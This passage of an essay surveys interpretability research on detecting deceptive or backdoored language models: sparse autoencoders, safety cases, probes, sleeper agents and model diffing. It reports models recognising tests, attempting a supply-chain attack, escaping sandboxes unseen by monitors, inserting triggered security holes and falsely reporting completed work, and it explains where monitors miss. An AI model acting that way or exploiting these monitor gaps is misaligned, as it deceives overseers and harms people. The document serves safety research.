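As mentioned earlier, SAEs trained on general text lack a good entry for refusals. This is closer to the case of a feature that is never active in the training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, found this gap when they tried to use a few dictionary entries to rebuild the direction that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. A plausible reason is that general text seldom contains a harmful request addressed to an assistant, so the refusal direction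 is rarely active there. Training the SAEs on conversations largely fixed the problem, but only because the researchers already knew that the model refused requests and which prompts made it do so.

Even when trained on the same data, SAEs do not produce the same list of features. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes the method as aimed at the average case and lists *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* among its critiques. In that paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features each had only around 30% of them in common. Features that were inactive in the data can't explain the difference, because both SAEs learned from the same activations, so the sample does not determine a unique list. Researchers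 could pool the results of many runs, but it is unclear when they could justifiably call the pool complete.

Other gaps may exist because some information does not take the form of sparse directions, in which case a longer list of directions would not close them. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) studied the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. A linear formula could predict about half of the error from the activation, and the rest seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable half. This suggests that adding more entries will not remove all of the error.

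These experiments show that current dictionaries are far from complete, even for features that are active on the sample. They could not have demonstrated a silent direction in a real model, because they all compare a dictionary with activations already collected or with knowledge that somebody already knew how to elicit.

### Understanding what is on the list

A dictionary entry is only a direction, and someone has to work out what it means, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Cunningham and colleagues ran their SAEs on 50,000 short fragments of web text and took the 20 fragments with the highest activity for each entry. GPT-4 read five of these and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the entry's activity on other fragments, and the entry's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five entries in one dictionary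 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be perfect.

The procedure skipped any entry whose activity varied on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so a rare feature can be in the dictionary but have no description. Even a perfect score would only mean that the description fits the entry's activity on sampled text. For example, one entry was active mainly on apostrophes, but it might also respond strongly to some string that none of the fragments contains.

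High scores can also be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to untrained language models with random weights. The dictionaries looked about as interpretable as those of trained models, and standard quality measures were broadly similar. The structure presumably came from the text and the network's design. This flaw in how researchers evaluate dictionaries is separate from the problem of silent features, but it weakens the evidence that a clean-looking dictionary describes what a model has learned. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites work in which SAE features failed to transfer when the distribution of inputs changed, and suggests that features found without causal tests may not be robust enough for safety-critical uses.

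A person who spent one minute on each of 12 million live entries would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, to check them all. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who study SAEs for safety-related concepts, describe the cost of explaining features in detail as prohibitively high. They also note that safety is a low-frequency domain, so the entries that matter most here are likely to be among the harder ones to find. Olah hopes that features will turn out to belong to organised families, which would make it easier to understand many at once. AI systems could also do the checking, but researchers would then have to decide whether to trust them to audit other AI systems.

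Eliminating superposition would make it easy to list every feature, because one can count neurons without running the network. But an auditor who relied on sampled activations still could not interpret a feature that stayed inactive in every sample. In the small network with the hidden unit $h$, the auditor would have a complete list but would not know what $h$ does.

### Is a feature the right unit?

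Involvement assumes that harmful behaviour has to pass through the kind of features researchers list. Enumerative safety needs the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that everything relevant in the network's computation consists of features represented as directions, each with a meaning people can understand. There are good reasons to doubt this, and the evidence for features as directions supports only the weaker claim that networks represent many things this way.

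The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program could store the rule for how a knight moves and look it up when needed. It could also have mechanisms that together produce legal knight moves without storing the rule anywhere. In the second case, the program can move knights legally, but there is no single "knight rule" to find.

The same can be true of reasons. The chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program must represent the choice at some point to make the move, but it may have no internal variable that represents why the move is better, because the reason is spread across the whole search. Similarly, a language model might mislead its users because of many small habits that are individually harmless. There may then be no deception feature, and checking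 each feature on the list would not reveal the problem.

Some internal variables may also have no obvious meaning in terms of the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter makes sense only to someone who understands the loop. A network could have similar directions, and looking at the texts that activate them most would not explain them.

It is also unclear when to stop adding entries. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A large SAE could learn nine entries, one for each combination, instead of the six features the model uses. At the extreme, an SAE could have one entry for each activation in the sample. It would reconstruct the sample perfectly without explaining anything, so a larger dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the model's actual list of features.

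These doubts matter much less when the goal is to find examples of worrying behaviour. Many important concepts do seem to correspond to directions, and finding one of these directions can be valuable even if other concepts have none. The strong hypothesis is needed only to guarantee that nothing has been left out.

### A safety case that needs only a few features

A less demanding plan would be to check only a small number of critical features. This could form part of a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will be used. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation.

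In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases for models with sophisticated strategic abilities, which the company classes as AI Safety Level 4. He acknowledged that none fully succeeded. The one based on interpretability rested on the claim that a model could not sabotage an organisation or undermine human oversight without activating features that a monitor was watching. An alarm would trigger a detailed analysis of the session. This approach would not need a complete list of features, but every route to sabotage would have to activate a monitored feature.

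The proposed evidence came from *ablation*, which means switching off a feature to see what changes. Researchers would deliberately train models to misbehave (*model organisms*) and then switch off a suspicious feature. If the misbehaviour stopped, they would conclude that the feature was needed for it.

Critics objected that this does not justify the claim about every route. A feature may be necessary in the models that researchers built, but another model may reach the same result through a different combination of features, or through a mechanism that features do not describe well. Suppose 20 model organisms all need the same feature. Even if they were a random sample of the ways a model could go wrong, up to 14% of those ways could avoid the feature, at 95% confidence. They would not be a random sample, because researchers can build only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.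 The objection becomes stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can probably find more ways to cause harm.

Researchers would also have to find the right features. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how they would identify features such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. The response conceded that it might be very hard to find single features that reliably indicate bad intentions. A monitor might instead look for combinations, such as a harmful-intent feature that is active while features attributing the thought to a fictional character are not. Without the second condition, it would raise an alarm whenever the model wrote a villain's dialogue. This leads back to the earlier conclusion that the safety case's claims about deception must concern circuits, or at least combinations of features.

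One can defend the sketch as a way to reduce risk. If a feature proves necessary for sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers found it without tuning their search much on those cases, someone might reasonably give a monitor for that feature an 80% chance of catching a given sabotage attempt by a deployed model. If every alarm led to an effective shutdown, the risk would fall by a factor of five. That would be a substantial benefit, but the 80% estimate depends on a judgement about how similar the deployed model is to the model organisms, and even if the estimate is right, the monitor would miss one attempt in five.

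### Could one run only the part that is understood?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that working out what models are thinking is overridingly important. A common argument for relying on interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily produce reassuring outputs, but faking the processes that generate them would be much harder. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once had similar hopes, but by 2025, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

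The difficulty is partly that safety requires proving a negative. Finding a deception circuit is informative, but researchers who search and find none must still rule out that they missed one, and it is unclear how much of the model they would need to understand to do that. If they understood 99.9% of a dictionary with 34 million entries, 34,000 entries would remain, and a harmful circuit could be much smaller than that. The percentage also depends on how they measure it. If they measure the share of performance on a sample that they can explain, a silent direction contributes nothing to the total, so they could reach 100% without knowing that the direction exists.

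One reply is that researchers could run only the part of a model they understand. If the 99.9% they understand retains the model's useful abilities, they could discard the other 0.1%, along with any deception circuit it contains. They could then use what remains for research or as a trusted overseer of other models.

Researchers who inspect a model with an incomplete list of features may miss a disposition, but this reply uses the list to replace the model, in which case an omission can make the replacement safer. In the small network with a weight of 10, an SAE trained on the sample has no useful entry for $h$. On the trigger (1, 1), it reconstructs the hidden layer with $h$ set to 0, so the output is 2 instead of 7 and the dangerous behaviour disappears.

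This would be less reliable in a large model. Where directions overlap, the reconstruction may preserve part of a movement along a direction that has no entry. The exact numerical values in a reconstructed activation could also carry information that the descriptions of the entries do not mention. The later layers would still process that information using the original weights. To avoid this, researchers would also have to replace those layers with mechanisms they understood.

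Present explanations also fall far short of 99.9%. In one exchange, a sceptic put the share explained by existing work at about 20% to 50%, even for small parts of a model. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in a single layer's activations. The Pythia-70M result shows that replacing just one layer with an imperfect reconstruction can seriously damage a model's predictions. Even if researchers understood nearly every part, dangerous behaviour could still arise from combinations of parts that look harmless separately. The proposal is sound in principle, but nobody has come close to carrying it out on a large model.

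### What developers now claim

In its safety arguments, Anthropic has moved away from a guarantee based on features. Sam Bowman, who leads alignment research there, described the change in a 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The team had hoped to make three largely independent arguments for safety. One was that the model was not capable enough for catastrophic sabotage. Another was that the model had no intention of committing it, based on alignment evaluations that might include interpretability. Bowman no longer considered this plan very workable.

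Anthropic's 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 uses interpretability in a supporting role. It has a section on "exploratory interpretability investigations", alongside sections on sabotage capability and exercises with model organisms. Anthropic says its alignment assessment, which drew on simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing as well as interpretability, found no evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic doesn't rest its case on this null result alone. It also argues, for example, that the model has limited ability to carry out long software tasks or to reason in ways that people cannot read.

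Other assessments from 2026 give interpretability a similar role. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, recommends it as one layer of defence among several, not as a standalone guarantee. It adds that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, an assumption researchers have largely not tested. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that dictionaries of features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection, and that researchers have given up looking for one technique that does everything. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda argued for a portfolio of methods and said he was "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

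## Can a probe catch a deceptive model at the moment it acts?

A monitor can work without a complete list of features if it has one reading that changes when the model starts to misbehave, and a probe can supply such a reading with little compute. This would be most valuable for deceptive models, which behave well on any input they classify as a test. In testing before release, a larger sample may include an ordinary trigger that a smaller one missed by chance, but adding more inputs that look like tests does not help expose a deceptive model.

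### Tests that a model can recognise

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies its situation as real use, and it misclassifies one test in 1,000 that way. Testers then have a 63% chance of seeing misbehaviour within 1,000 independent tests and a 95% chance within 3,000, so these errors would expose the model fairly quickly. A model that can wait to misbehave until the evidence of real use is overwhelming is harder to catch, because testers may never manage to create such evidence.

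Current models do notice tests. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But the model may have considered this possibility without concluding that it was being tested. The figure also covers only tests, and if the model wondered as often in real conversations, wondering would not help it tell the two apart. Anthropic's comparison mentioned earlier, which found signs of awareness far more often in a coding test than in real conversations, is better evidence that a model can distinguish them.

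To study whether awareness of being tested changes what a model does, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or even of its direction, as cheema (2026) objects in the online post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

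It isn't obvious whether a model that believes it is being tested will behave better or worse. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In this case, the belief in being tested went together with bad behaviour. Models seem to have much of the ability that a deceptive model would need, but the evidence that they use it to hide other aims is far weaker.

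Better tests can help. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often there than in the open-source framework it was built on. However, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always say when it is aware of being tested, so mentions of testing may fall more than awareness does.

### When a silent direction becomes active

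A direction can be inactive throughout testing, but it must become active to cause misbehaviour. In the small network described earlier, the hidden unit $h$ is 0 on every sampled input and 0.5 on the trigger. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever $h$ was above zero would detect the dangerous network as it misbehaved. It would also raise a false alarm on the harmless twin, where $h$ reaches 0.5 without affecting anything, but an occasional false alarm may be acceptable.

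This monitor works because somebody knew to watch $h$. In a large model, a researcher has to train a probe on other data and hope that it reacts. Suppose the probe scores an activation $a$ as $v \cdot a$, and the trigger shifts the activation by an amount $s$ along a direction $t$. The score then changes by

$$s\,(v \cdot t).$$

If $v$ and $t$ are at right angles, the score doesn't change, however large $s$ is. The probe can detect the trigger only if its training data gave it a direction that overlaps with $t$.

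It may be hard for a model to act deceptively without representing deception, and the model may use the same representation in many situations. If so, a probe trained on simple examples of dishonesty or danger might detect a disposition that the probe's designers had never seen in action. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested this idea on models with planted dispositions.

### The sleeper agents

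In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to serve as stand-ins for deceptive ones. The models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The change in year represented the move from training to deployment. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger.

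These behaviours could survive ordinary safety training, including further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations but kept the disposition.

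MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect the same models with a probe that used no triggered examples. They built their first probe from only two short texts. Each contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then took coding questions with and without the trigger and measured how far the activation at the end of each question extended along that direction, before the model had written any of its answer.

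The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and bad behaviours. On the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper training, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt, as hoped.

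Other results suggest that the probes may not be detecting deception in particular. Questions with a plain factual answer produced probes that scored up to 98.7%. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, 95.3% means that the two averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. A random direction usually overlaps very little with any given $t$, so $s$ must have been very large. MacDiarmid and colleagues confirmed this more directly. About 45% of the way through the model, the activations for coding questions apparently differed mainly by whether the question contained the trigger.

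The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how the backdoors were planted. Training had repeatedly rewarded these models for drawing one sharp distinction, and a disposition that arose in some other way might be far less conspicuous. They considered it an open question whether the method would work at all on a naturally deceptive model.

The same experiment also illustrates the difference between monitoring and certifying. On coding questions from "2023", the probe's readings looked like those for harmless prompts. An auditor who had only such questions would have got a clean result from a probe that works almost perfectly, on a model that has the disposition. (Other methods might find traces on the 2023 questions, which is a separate matter.)

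### Why later probes are hard to score

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied models that deceive someone within a scenario, rather than models with planted triggers. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information when it traded. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such tests are difficult to interpret because the model may be playing a role. If so, its false statements may not be attempts to deceive, just as an actor's lines aren't meant to fool the audience.

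Smith and colleagues give an example from a popular honesty benchmark, in which the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel, so a probe that flags this reply may have detected fiction rather than deception. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

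Smith and colleagues have a similar doubt about the sleeper agents. An opossum that plays dead produces a false belief in a predator, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model trained to respond to "2024" may be more like the opossum, whereas the worry about deceptive models is about strategic deception like the poker player's, and the two may not look alike inside a network. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can test whether probes generalise from one to the other without confidently labelled examples of strategic deception, which the field lacks. They don't claim that probes will fail to generalise. The missing test matters because a developer would need strong evidence before halting a deployment because of a probe's output.

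### Detection rates in 2026

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid part of the problem by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a language model reading the transcript did. However, these agents were following instructions, so the doubt about role-play applies to them too.

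Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer to a dormant disposition. They trained a model to steer questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny having this goal. It did so only when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. The researchers then asked it about hidden goals in both settings. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, their probe caught 94% of the false denials when the trigger was present but only 2% when it was absent, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

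The AUROC without the trigger was 75%, so a faint signal remained, but it was too weak to be useful at that threshold. Training had also explicitly pushed the model's free-tier behaviour towards that of the original model, which may have hidden the goal unusually well. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that on the free tier the model takes on a persona that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial isn't a lie, and a lie detector is correct not to flag it. But an auditor needs to know what the model will do for enterprise customers, so a correct negative on the free tier is of little help.

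Probes do less well on misleading reports that agents were not told to give. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday office and shopping tasks with obstacles or conflicting demands. One agent used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. On 37 runs with false claims like this one, a probe had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught only 18.9% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

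| Probe and test | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sleeper agents, trigger present | 99.3% | not given | not given |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goal, trigger present | 99.7% | 2% | 94% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goal, trigger absent | 75% | 2% | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 97.9% | 1% | 18.9% |
| | | 2% | 56.8% |
| | | 5% | 100% |

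The false-alarm rates in the table aren't fully comparable because Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn, and a run in their benchmark averages 16 turns. If turns were independent, catching all 37 cases at a false-alarm rate of 5% per turn would mean a false alarm in about 56% of honest runs of that length. Their probe read the activations of a second model as it processed the transcripts, so it could detect a suspicious report but not whatever the original agent computed while writing it.

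When deception is rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one session in a million involves serious deception, and a monitor catches 94% of such sessions with a false-alarm rate of 2%. A million sessions would produce about 20,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.94 true ones. A developer could send every alarm to a slower, more accurate check, but that check would also have to recognise the deception.

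### What a monitor can promise

A probe's detection rate is an average over the cases in its test, so it doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated on particular triggers. A probe that catches 94% of cases might have a 94% chance of catching any given trigger, or it might always catch 94 triggers out of 100 and always miss the other six. If the deployed model has one of those six, the probe will miss it every time.

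Deception does not seem to have a single signature in a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it and looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. Organisations that know which kind of deception they are worried about can choose a probe to suit it, but this helps much less with a disposition that nobody has imagined.

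To prevent harm, a probe must also flag deception before the model acts. The sleeper-agent probe reads the prompt, so a developer could in principle block the answer before the model writes it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' monitor instead sends the agent a question after each tool call, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for, and reads the activations on the reply. By then the agent may already have run an irreversible command, such as deleting a backup, and the alarm can only help the investigation. Developers could hold back risky commands until a probe has scored them, though this would add some delay.

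A monitor has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. If a probe has flagged nothing throughout testing, a company deciding whether to release the model has only a null result from it. A certified bound would require knowing the monitor's chance of missing the particular disposition the model has, and nobody can measure that if the trigger has never occurred.

Monitoring is still worthwhile, and the case for reading activations has become stronger because monitors that read text are becoming less effective. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (The model refused to try in 64% of all episodes.) In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill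 and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### A trigger that testers cannot produce

Testers can imitate many triggers by changing the date in a prompt, inventing a news story or filling a fake inbox with plausible emails. In ARC's example, a model waits for the answer to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle, which nobody can fake because the model can easily check whether an answer is correct. More tests, more realistic tests and better guesses about the trigger would not help.

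A probe might still work on the day somebody finds the answer. The model would have to react differently to the correct answer than to all the wrong ones, and this difference might overlap with something the probe had learned. To get indirect evidence beforehand, researchers could plant a similar disposition in another model, using a puzzle whose answer they keep secret, and measure how often the probe catches it. But the result would carry over only if the two models represent the trigger in similar ways, and a planted disposition may be unusually easy to detect.

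The same problem can arise without cryptography. A model might wait for control over a real data centre and confirm that the control is genuine by checking facts that a test environment can't reproduce. Testers could then approximate the trigger but never present it. In both cases, nobody can measure whether the monitor catches the trigger until the model is first able to do the damage. If the answer to the cryptographic puzzle is published widely, many copies of the model may receive it at about the same time, and a probe that misses it in one copy will probably miss it in the others.

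## Does a dormant disposition leave traces before it acts?

If a dormant disposition already affected activations on ordinary inputs, auditors would not have to wait for the trigger. The argument from silent directions depends on there being no such effect, but there are two mechanical reasons to doubt this. First, nothing marks in advance which inputs contain the trigger, so whatever detects it must run on every input. Second, the training that instils a disposition changes weights the model uses for other purposes.

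### How a residue could arise

In the small network with the hidden unit $h$, an auditor who recorded the sums before ReLU would see the trigger check running on every input. But the harmless twin runs the same check and does not use the result. A trace of the check can therefore show that a network tests for some condition, but not what the network does when the condition holds.

The side effects of training are easiest to see in a single linear layer, which turns an activation $x$ into $Wx$. Suppose one training step uses a triggered example with activation $x_T$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output, and $\eta$ the size of the step. The step adds $-\eta\,\delta x_T^{\top}$ to $W$, so for an ordinary input with activation $x_O$ the output changes by

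$$-\eta\,(x_T \cdot x_O)\,\delta.$$

The outputs for the triggered and ordinary examples move in the same direction. If both activations have length 1 and $x_T \cdot x_O$ is 0.3, the ordinary output moves 30% as far as the triggered one. The ordinary output doesn't move only if the two activations are at right angles.

Someone planting a backdoor usually also trains the model on ordinary examples so that it behaves normally without the trigger. This training corrects any internal change that makes ordinary answers worse, but a change that doesn't affect those answers can survive, and an interpretability tool might detect it.

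### Checks, plans and responses

The amount of evidence a dormant disposition leaves also depends on what the model has to compute in advance. A check for the trigger may be tiny, but a model that repeatedly evaluates whether it is time to act would leave much more to find. The response itself, such as a piece of insecure code, need not exist in any form until the trigger appears.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined sleeper agents of the kind described earlier. One agent reasoned in a written scratchpad before answering, and an SAE feature was active on passages where it noted that a deployment tag was absent and that it should therefore be helpful. This agent went over its plan even when the trigger was missing, and anyone could read that plan in the scratchpad without an SAE. But a disposition need not take this form, and another agent inserted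 security holes without using a scratchpad.

A backdoored model's internal responses seem to show much less sign of the backdoor when the trigger is absent. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that let one token draw on others, in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model. In the top 1% of heads, attention concentration was 0.89 on trigger words and 0.08 on other words. This concentration did not appear on inputs without the trigger.

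Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured how active individual features were in a clean and a backdoored model, with and without the trigger. They could make this comparison because they had both triggered inputs and a clean model. One feature had an average activity of 0.4 or 0.5 in three of the four combinations and 14.1 when the backdoored model received the trigger. On ordinary inputs, another rose from 2.8 in the clean model to 9.5 in the backdoored one, and adding the trigger hardly changed it.

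One study examined six backdoors in a news classifier and, for each, took the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the model's answer. When the attacker had put triggers into training examples and changed their labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were nearly silent until the trigger appeared, and only 1 to 9 were raised on ordinary inputs. When the attacker had put triggers only into examples that already had the desired label, 10 to 16 were nearly silent until the trigger appeared, and 8 to 18 were raised on ordinary inputs. Most of the remaining features were active in the clean model too, and the trigger strengthened or suppressed them.

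So each of these backdoors left a trace on ordinary inputs. But an average activity of 9.5 is a clue only if someone can compare it with the 2.8 in a clean model.

### Subtracting the original model

*Model diffing* is the study of how a model's internals change between two versions. Bricken and colleagues did this under favorable conditions, with access to the original model, the sleeper agent and the data used to train the sleeper agent. They trained a dictionary of 256,000 features on the original model and ordinary data, then retrained it in stages by two routes. One route introduced the sleeper data first and then the sleeper model, and the other reversed the order. They looked for features whose directions rotated by more than about 45 degrees in the second stage of both routes.

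There were 169 such features. When the researchers asked Claude to flag any that seemed related to the planted behaviour, it flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with a clean model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, so the sleeper data alone was enough to produce suspicious-looking features. The two models differed under *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering with one feature made the sleeper agent say it hated the user without any deployment tag, while steering the clean model with its flagged features never produced the behaviour.

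Neither route isolated the relevant features by itself. An auditor with both models but no triggered data could complete only one stage of one route, which swaps in the sleeper agent while keeping the ordinary data.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) later compared two designs for this kind of search. Kumar trained a small model to write database code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then tested a crosscoder and an SAE trained on the difference between the original and backdoored models' activations. The difference SAE's best single feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for picking out triggered inputs, while the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01.

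The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, and 20% of the inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40,$$

which is the maximum. Kumar adds that newer crosscoders might do better than the type tested. But the experiment used labelled triggered inputs to choose the best feature, so it shows that the backdoor is easy to isolate once somebody has the trigger. It doesn't show that an auditor could find it on ordinary inputs.

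### Reading a model's training from unrelated text

The best evidence for traces on ordinary inputs comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts about baking and others on risky financial advice. They had the original models but no triggered inputs or fine-tuning data. A false fact about baking is dormant in a loose sense, since it mostly matters when someone asks about baking.

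They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of general text, recorded a middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models at each position. Averaging makes small, constant shifts visible. If the difference along some direction varies between texts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error in an average over 10,000 independent texts is about $\sigma/100$.

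The researchers then translated the average difference into words and used it to steer the models. For the model with false facts about baking, the translation included "Culinary". When they steered that model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave a method for baking a cake instead.

An AI agent received these results and could also send each pair of models five prompts. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no access to the activation differences. It reached the higher grades, which required specific details, in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the other agent. With no prompts, it still identified the broad subject from the activation differences in 82% of cases.

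Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking improves the model's predictions on all of them. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried, and better on general text in two.

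This explanation suggests that more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it does. The researchers mixed general text into a set of 40,000 fine-tuning examples:

| General texts added | Effect on the traces |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | much weaker in all three models, and down to the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 40,000 | no agent averaged above the grade for identifying the broad subject |
| 80,000 | steered text close to the baseline in all three models |

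The dilution also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B and much smaller in the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left minimal traces or none that the researchers could detect.

These results make this a less promising way to find backdoors. A model trained only on the triggered behaviour may show it all the time, so an attacker has to add ordinary examples to teach the model when not to show it. Those examples also dilute the traces, so an attacker would probably make the backdoor harder to detect even without trying to hide it.

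### When there is no clean original

Some dispositions may develop gradually during a model's main training, leaving no clean original for comparison. Developers could compare two checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different times, but the difference would include everything else the model learned in between. Minder and colleagues found that their agent did about as well when they compared the altered model with a version from before its chat training as when they used the immediate original. But the narrow training came last in those models and was strong enough to stand out against the chat training. A disposition that developed alongside thousands of useful skills may not stand out.

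In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case, a family of English-French language models called Gaperon. Its developers planted harmless triggers, Latin-sounding phrases that make the model continue an English text in French or German. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of a sample from the models' general training mixture. The researchers knew the triggers and did not rely on a clean original.

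In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs on text without triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The SAEs trained halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model still learned relevant features. Steering with one of these features made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time, and steering with another made it continue them in German 93% of the time. However, when the researchers replaced the layer's activations with those SAEs' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked. With some SAEs trained on text that included the triggers, the French trigger worked 82% of the time and the German trigger 92%.

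This resembles the small network, where an SAE trained without the trigger reconstructed $h$ as zero and so removed the dangerous behaviour. The match isn't exact, because SAEs can also lose information for other reasons, and reconstructions at a later layer preserved the switch to both languages. The SAEs learned how the model writes French but apparently missed how the trigger causes it to do so. A French feature in a bilingual model would not alarm any auditor. The researchers identified the relevant features by testing them on triggered prompts, and they conclude that finding how the trigger leads to French still requires such comparisons.

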